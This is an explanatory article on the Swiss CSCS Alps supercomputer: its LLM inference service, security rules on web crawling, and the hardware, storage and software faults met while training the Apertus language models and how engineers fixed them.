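Conciatore and colleagues published measurements from about a month of use, before they tuned the system for speed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus usually began to answer within half a second and then took about 42 milliseconds per token. Its full answers took 5.84 seconds on average. This is shorter than expected, since the paper gives a typical answer length of 200 to 500 tokens, and 200 tokens would take more than eight seconds at that speed. The 8-billion-parameter version took only 11 milliseconds per token, but its answers averaged 31.4 seconds at busy times because users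 often had it write more than 3,000 tokens of synthetic training data.

The service was lightly used. Over 48 hours in March 2026, the larger model generated about one million tokens. At 42 milliseconds per token, it could have generated about four million in a single continuous stream, and such systems can normally serve many users at once. One of the two days was a Sunday, which may partly explain the low figure.

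Conciatore and colleagues also report that the cluster had no unplanned downtime after its creation on 5 September 2025, despite several maintenance periods on Alps. This refers to the cluster as a whole, whose control software runs on the virtual machines. The models have to wait when the Alps nodes are unavailable, so users may not always have been able to get an answer.

In 2026 CSCS opened the inference service to all its users, alongside the release of Apertus 1.5. CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service* now lists nine models, including four variants of Apertus 1.5 and models from the Gemma, Qwen and GLM families. Usage counts against the computing budget of the user's project, and CSCS does not record requests or answers. CSCS warns users to expect interruptions because the service runs at only one site.

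The selection of models changes quickly. CSCS withdrew the original Apertus models in October 2026, 13 months after their release, and three other models in November. This makes it harder for researchers to repeat an experiment with the same model, although they can still run Apertus themselves because its weights are public. CSCS also no longer offers to host private models through this service, an option Conciatore and colleagues described in April. It refers users who need another model to sml, a tool developed by the Swiss AI community.

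### Why fine-tuning stays on Slurm

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task with a further, usually smaller round of training. Some of this work fits on a few GPUs and could run on Alpernetes. CSCS decided to keep it on Slurm because supporting it on both systems would mean solving the same GPU communication and dataset access problems twice.

In April 2026, CSCS was still exploring a simplified service on Kubernetes through which less experienced users would choose a model and upload their data. FirecREST would then submit the job to Slurm with settings that CSCS had already tested. Badly chosen settings can make a model lose existing abilities, so CSCS is considering safe defaults based on LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Experts would continue to write their own Slurm jobs.

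An early test supports the decision. Conciatore and colleagues trained a small image classifier on two nodes with eight GPUs in total and compared the network connections:

| System | Connection between nodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Ordinary management network | 3,779 seconds |
| Kubernetes | One Slingshot link, standard internet protocol | 1,165 seconds |
| Kubernetes | Four Slingshot links, standard internet protocol | 1,550 seconds |
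| Slurm | Slingshot's native protocol | 81 seconds |

Even the fastest Kubernetes run took about 14 times as long as the Slurm run. On Clariden, hooks provide the software that lets NCCL use Slingshot directly, but the Kubernetes containers did not yet have it. The engineers chose a small model to expose network delays, so the difference would probably be smaller for a large language model, because the GPUs would spend more time calculating.

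Slow connections also caused requests to time out when CSCS tried to split one large model, GLM-5, across two Alpernetes nodes. CSCS now serves the newer GLM-5.3 but does not document whether the model uses more than one node.

### Should CSCS serve models as well as train them?

National supercomputing centres exist mainly for calculations that are too large for other machines. Training a large language model is clearly such a calculation, but answering many separate requests often is not, because each copy of a model can work independently and may need only a few GPUs. CSCS's engineers have argued both for and against using a supercomputer to serve these requests, and four of them co-wrote both the cautious 2025 paper and the more ambitious 2026 one.

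In 2025 Schuppli and colleagues described large-scale training as "arguably the HPC mandate" and wanted CSCS to concentrate on science that needs large-scale computing. They noted that a public centre has few staff for extra services and cannot guarantee academic users strict availability levels. They still proposed a Kubernetes system for inference, partly so that users could later move their services elsewhere.

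Reserving nodes for a model also wastes capacity when demand falls at night, because those nodes cannot run Slurm jobs. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps had been fully loaded practically from the start, largely because of AI, so every idle node delays someone else's work. A dozen nodes are less than half a percent of the GH200 nodes, so the loss is still small, but it would grow with the service. CSCS is exploring a system that would keep a few nodes for inference permanently and borrow more from Slurm when demand rises.

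Conciatore and colleagues argue that training alone does not give Switzerland control over its AI. If CSCS offered only training, researchers might have to adapt and use their models on commercial clouds, and moving petabytes of data there would often be impractical. They also expect AI weather models to answer requests for particular places and times. Such a service, they say, could generate tens of terabytes within minutes, which would require a supercomputer's storage and network. European programmes that open supercomputers to small companies create further demand for services that are easier to use than a job queue.

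These arguments are strongest for large or sensitive datasets. For hospitals, CSCS is designing isolated clusters in which the hospital would hold the encryption keys and run all the software, so that CSCS could not read patient records. In April 2026 the design still needed outside assessment and certification. The arguments are weaker for general-purpose chatbots, and Conciatore and colleagues accept that conventional clouds may serve small inference workloads more efficiently. CSCS has decided to support both kinds of work, and it announced the inference service as a contribution to its mission.

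### Web crawling and security

CSCS forbids researchers to crawl the web from Alps to collect training text for language models. While preparing Apertus, researchers sent large numbers of requests to websites over CSCS's 400-gigabit-per-second internet connection, for example to check whether publishers had opted out of AI training. To internet providers, the traffic looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with requests.

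The providers' systems raised alerts, and Coles and colleagues feared that the providers would block CSCS's addresses. Many vClusters share the centre's public addresses and reputation, so a block could have cut off researchers in other fields from outside services they needed.

CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring. Users can still reach the internet from Alps, but they may not download in bulk from websites that have not agreed to the traffic. A firewall monitors outgoing connections, and CSCS can cut off a suspicious node or job. Schuppli and colleagues mention slightly more flexible rules for Kubernetes systems outside Alps.

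Letting users bring their own software creates other risks. Attackers can hide harmful code in a model that users download, or publish it under the name of a library that researchers expect to install. Links in old datasets may now lead to malware. CSCS recommends container registries that scan for known vulnerabilities, and it warns users about code and models from unknown sources. It has also caught attempts to misuse the machine directly, including an attempt to run a program that solves captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

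## What failed when Apertus was trained, and how it was repaired

Apertus was the first large language model that researchers developed entirely on Alps. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Pre-training, the longest stage, taught it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage ran from March to early August 2025 on up to 4,096 GPUs at once. The team finished the larger model first and released both in early September.

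Coles and colleagues, most of whom work at CSCS, give the most detailed account of the failures. Some of them work at NVIDIA and HPE, whose products had several of the defects. They know the causes firsthand, but an outside engineer might disagree with them about how many of the faults CSCS and its suppliers could have caught earlier.

### The size of the run

Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives a total of 15 trillion tokens. After the repairs, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. At that rate, training would take 59 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 5.8 million GPU hours, which is consistent with the GPU hours used.

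Training took more GPU time than the around 6 million GPU hours counted in the technical report, which leaves out failures, downtime, the slow early runs and the time spent loading the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the model again with a working setup would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, about a third of which would go to overheads.

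A model of this size does not fit into one GPU's memory, so the team split each layer among the four GPUs of a node, where connections are fastest, and divided the layers among several nodes. Many groups of nodes each held a copy of the model and worked on different text. The groups had to combine their results after every training step.

### Slow storage

Early in the campaign, identical jobs ran at very different speeds. Engineers compared the training logs with measurements from the rest of Alps and found two main causes: a driver fault and the shared file system. Other users' programs were slowing the file system, so the GPUs had to wait for training text.

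The tokenized text filled about 63 terabytes. Reading it once over 59 days requires an average of only 12 megabytes per second, which a laptop's drive could supply. The file system had to deliver more because several processes needed the same text, but total volume was probably not the main difficulty. A single late read can stall a training step, and late reads are common on a busy file system.

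The team moved the text to flash storage and wrote checkpoints to the hard disks, as CSCS now recommends. Training speed then became much steadier, although other users' work still caused small fluctuations.

The Apertus team also slowed down other users when it converted text into tokens before training. The conversion and the trial runs to find the best settings for it put so much load on the file system that other researchers temporarily had trouble using it. With those settings, the conversion took only about 60 node-hours, compared with roughly 1.5 million for training. Coles and colleagues concluded that CSCS has to plan such short jobs as carefully as the training itself.

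The storage problem returned when the team began training the 8-billion-parameter model. A smaller model needs less computation per token, so training reads text faster, even on fewer nodes. The engineers concluded that large datasets may need more striping, which spreads each file over several storage servers. Striping had already solved a similar problem with the container image, a file of about 20 gigabytes that every node had to read at the start of a job.

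Such problems also occur on machines built only for AI. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs that passed its initial tests without major trouble. When the operators scaled up to 60 nodes, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The nodes were sending many small, scattered requests instead of the long, continuous reads the operators had expected. Changes to the files and the storage system cut the time to less than eight minutes.

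### Memory and driver faults

Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory to reopen them quickly. On the GH200, where the CPU and GPU share memory, Linux sometimes put these copies in the GPU's part. It should have removed them when a training job needed the space, but a defect in the interaction between Linux and NVIDIA's driver often prevented this. Jobs then ran out of GPU memory, on different nodes each time.

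CSCS cleared the copies before each job and admitted a node only if at least 90% of its GPU memory was available. This helped at the start, but the copies could build up again during a long run. NVIDIA fixed the defect in version 570 of its driver.

Another driver feature caused the unpredictable speed of the early runs. To speed up programs, it counted how often the GPU used each piece of data in the processor's memory and moved the most used pieces to GPU memory. But the counters sent large numbers of interrupts, signals that make a processor core stop its current work and respond. Any part of the training program that ran on an affected core slowed down. CSCS switched the feature off until it could install a corrected driver.

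Nodes also crashed during long jobs because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. A developer had reported and patched the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps in 2025 still contained it. To avoid waiting for a new kernel, the engineers added their own version of the fix to the NVIDIA driver. CSCS had designed the vCluster system partly to avoid slow vendor updates, but still depended on those updates for the kernel.

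Some standard Linux settings were also unsuitable. Linux can manage memory in larger blocks than usual, which helps many programs but slowed Apertus. CSCS added a Slurm option that lets users turn this off for their own jobs. CSCS also confined system programs to the CPU's memory, so they no longer took up GPU memory.

### Network faults

The engineers measured how fast groups of GPUs exchanged data and found that the exchanges slowed as they added nodes. With HPE and NVIDIA, they traced the problem to libfabric, the software library for Slingshot.

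To fetch data from another node's memory, a node first sends a short request. Slingshot divides traffic into classes so that urgent messages do not have to wait behind large transfers, but libfabric sent some of these requests in the default class. When the network was busy, congestion delayed those requests, and the GPUs had to wait for their data. The fix, included in libfabric since version 2.2, assigns the requests to the proper class.

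A simpler fault made communication unstable and restarts slow. NVIDIA's communication library uses a plugin to connect to libfabric, and the team had combined versions of the library and plugin that did not work well together. The engineers fixed this by choosing a tested pair of versions.

### Why rare faults became common

Some jobs crashed as soon as they started, but the engineers could not easily reproduce the crash in tests. The cause was an NVIDIA library that compiles code for the GPU while a program is starting, though the engineers first suspected the training program. The library failed only occasionally, but one failure was enough to stop the whole job, so the largest jobs almost never started. Apertus depended on the PyTorch version in NVIDIA's old container, so the team could not immediately switch to a newer one. Instead, it built its own container with a corrected copy of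 the library.

Coles and colleagues report a similar fault in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Each node ran several copies of the model, and each copy used a randomly chosen port, a number that other programs use to contact it. Sometimes two copies on the same node got the same port, and the job failed. The probability of this was about 0.6% at small scale but about 78% on 256 nodes.

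Coles and colleagues do not explain how the two figures are related, but a short calculation approximately connects them. If each node independently has a 0.6% chance of a collision, the chance that all 256 nodes avoid one is 0.994^256, or about 21%, so the job would fail about 79% of the time. A test on a few nodes would almost always succeed, even though the program was practically unusable at full scale.

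Hardware failures also become more frequent as a job grows. If a machine consists of identical parts that fail independently, the average time between failures is the average for one part divided by the number of parts. For example, if a failure occurs every three hours on 1,024 nodes, each node fails about once every 128 days. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements by Kokolis and colleagues that confirm this pattern for jobs on more than 32 GPUs.

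During reinforcement learning, each GPU also loaded its own copy of the model, about 150 gigabytes, from storage. Together, these reads far exceeded what the file system could handle. The engineers changed the program so that one process read the model and sent it to the others over the network. The software was also immature, and each attempt to build a container with compatible versions took eight to ten hours. After the repairs, jobs could run for 18 to 24 hours without interruption.

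### How often to save a checkpoint

A failed training job loses everything the model has learned since the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss, but saving them also takes time. The Young–Daly formula gives the best interval:

T = √(2 × C × M)

Here T is the time between checkpoints, C is the time to save one, and M is the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which wastes a further fraction T/(2M). Their sum is smallest when the two fractions are equal, and solving for T gives the formula. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) presents slightly longer versions of the formula that also account for the time to save a checkpoint and recover from a failure.

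The Apertus team used the formula to choose a checkpoint interval of 250 training steps. At full scale, each step covered 16.8 million tokens and took just under six seconds, so the team saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes.

This interval is longer than the published figures suggest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the time needed to save a checkpoint at "a few seconds" and the time between failures at "a few hours". With five seconds and three hours, the formula gives an interval of five and a half minutes. The team may have assumed that saving takes longer, or may have wanted to limit the load on storage. A full checkpoint of the later Apertus 1.5 model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes.

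The program wrote checkpoints in the background, which slowed training only slightly. CSCS extended the time limit for these jobs to 48 hours and kept spare nodes ready to replace any that failed. Slurm sent each job a signal a few minutes before its time ran out so that it could save a last checkpoint. Each job also queued its successor, and a Slurm setting prevented the two from running at the same time.

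### Speed after the repairs

The figure of 723 tokens per second per GPU comes from a test on 4,096 GPUs, in which the 70-billion-parameter model reached a strong-scaling efficiency of about 80%. Strong-scaling efficiency is 100% if doubling the number of GPUs halves the time needed for a fixed amount of work.

Every run in this test used a training step of 16.8 million tokens, and the smallest run used 32 GPUs. With 128 times as many GPUs, training was about 102 times as fast. The lost capacity went mostly to communication and waiting.

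Some of this speed came from optimizations rather than from fixing faults. The training program had been sending many small messages between GPUs, each with its own delay, so the engineers combined them into fewer, larger ones. They also used an NVIDIA feature that shifts power from the GPU's memory to its processing units, which helps because language model training depends more on calculation than on memory speed.

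The team tried to speed up training by switching to FP8, a less precise number format. Training ran about 26% faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the model's prediction error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier state of the model and the original format. Apart from this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the learning process as extremely stable, and nearly all the problems came from the machine and its software.

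### What the vCluster design contributed

CSCS temporarily added nodes to Clariden so that the team could meet its release deadline. The cluster grew to about 1,500 nodes during the campaign, compared with about 1,200 now. CSCS could also reserve enough nodes for Apertus to keep progressing when other urgent work took up most of Alps.

Separating the clusters also made repairs easier. Engineers could test drivers and system settings on the training nodes without disturbing weather forecasters or physicists, whereas on Piz Daint such tests would have affected all users. They could also install urgent updates on other clusters and postpone them on the nodes training Apertus. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the machine learning engineers could change these nodes without help from the system engineers.

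But the separation did not extend to the file system, so Apertus and other projects slowed one another down. Moving the data to flash storage reduced the interference but did not eliminate it, because other projects use the flash storage too.

Some delays were unrelated to software. CSCS cools Alps with water pumped from Lake Lugano, from a depth of 45 metres according to PSI's *Merlin-7*, an article about the Paul Scherrer Institute's cluster. A storm interrupted this cooling during training. Apertus also competed for nodes with work connected to the Gordon Bell Prize. Coles and colleagues advise other centres to allow time in their schedules for such interruptions.

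### Did the same faults return with Apertus 1.5?

CSCS (2026) announced the release of Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that by September the Swiss company Proton was offering it in its AI assistant. The team continued training the earlier models, using another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. It also taught them to understand images and audio.

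*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report for the new models, puts the main training runs at about 2 million GPU hours. The whole project received 9 million, which also covered experiments, later training stages and some related work. Several of the old problems returned, often in a slightly different form.

Storage again made the training speed vary. The team had moved its text from temporary storage to backed-up hard disks to protect it from automatic deletion. The backup process then slowed reads, so the team had to move the text to flash storage with proper striping. Some team members had kept other data in temporary directories, and parts of the tokenized text disappeared mid-project, but the team recreated them.

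Scattered files also contributed to the failure of the first run of the 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody had a complete list of the data, so the model was trained without the best English web pages, the mathematics or the computer code. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the model, was also too high. The team discarded the run and started again. The repeated stage took about 45,000 GPU hours.

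Earlier experience helped most with network problems. On 256 nodes, training ran about ten times slower, but only after restarting from a checkpoint. CSCS engineers traced the slowdown to a limit in the network software and added a fix to the environment all users share. For larger runs, the team prevented another severe slowdown by turning on the communication method that HPE had corrected during the first campaign.

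A system update left some jobs unable to connect their nodes. To guard against later updates, the team put some of the network software in its own container instead of relying on the copy CSCS supplies. This gave the team more control but also more maintenance work. The team also ran CSCS's node checks before every job. It kept compiled code on the individual nodes because storing it on the shared file system had caused crashes during the first campaign.

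To collect images, the team contacted a very large number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists. After repeated requests to these sites, internet providers blocked an address that Apertus shared with other users of Alps, as CSCS had feared would happen during the first campaign. The team stopped downloading and built a filter that checks every address against several lists of dangerous sites. In its first full run, the filter rejected fewer than one in 10,000 downloads.

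Failures and restarts still took up a lot of time. The three main training stages of the larger model lasted 734 hours and took 101 jobs, an average of about seven hours each. Some of these jobs ended because their reserved time ran out, so there were fewer than 101 failures. Xu and colleagues calculate that starting jobs, handling checkpoints and waiting before failures reduced the overall training speed by about 30%. This is close to the one-third overhead estimated for the first Apertus, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same losses.

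The tuned 70-billion-parameter model processed about 750 tokens per second per GPU on 256 nodes, roughly as many as its predecessor. During the actual training on 512 nodes, the rate was 713 in the first stage and 428 in the third.

Other projects also limited the team's access to Alps. For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. Later, the larger model's training had to stop before it had used all the image and audio data, because the nodes went to the next Apertus training campaign. Xu and colleagues believe the early stop is one reason the larger model is little better than the smaller one at understanding images and audio.
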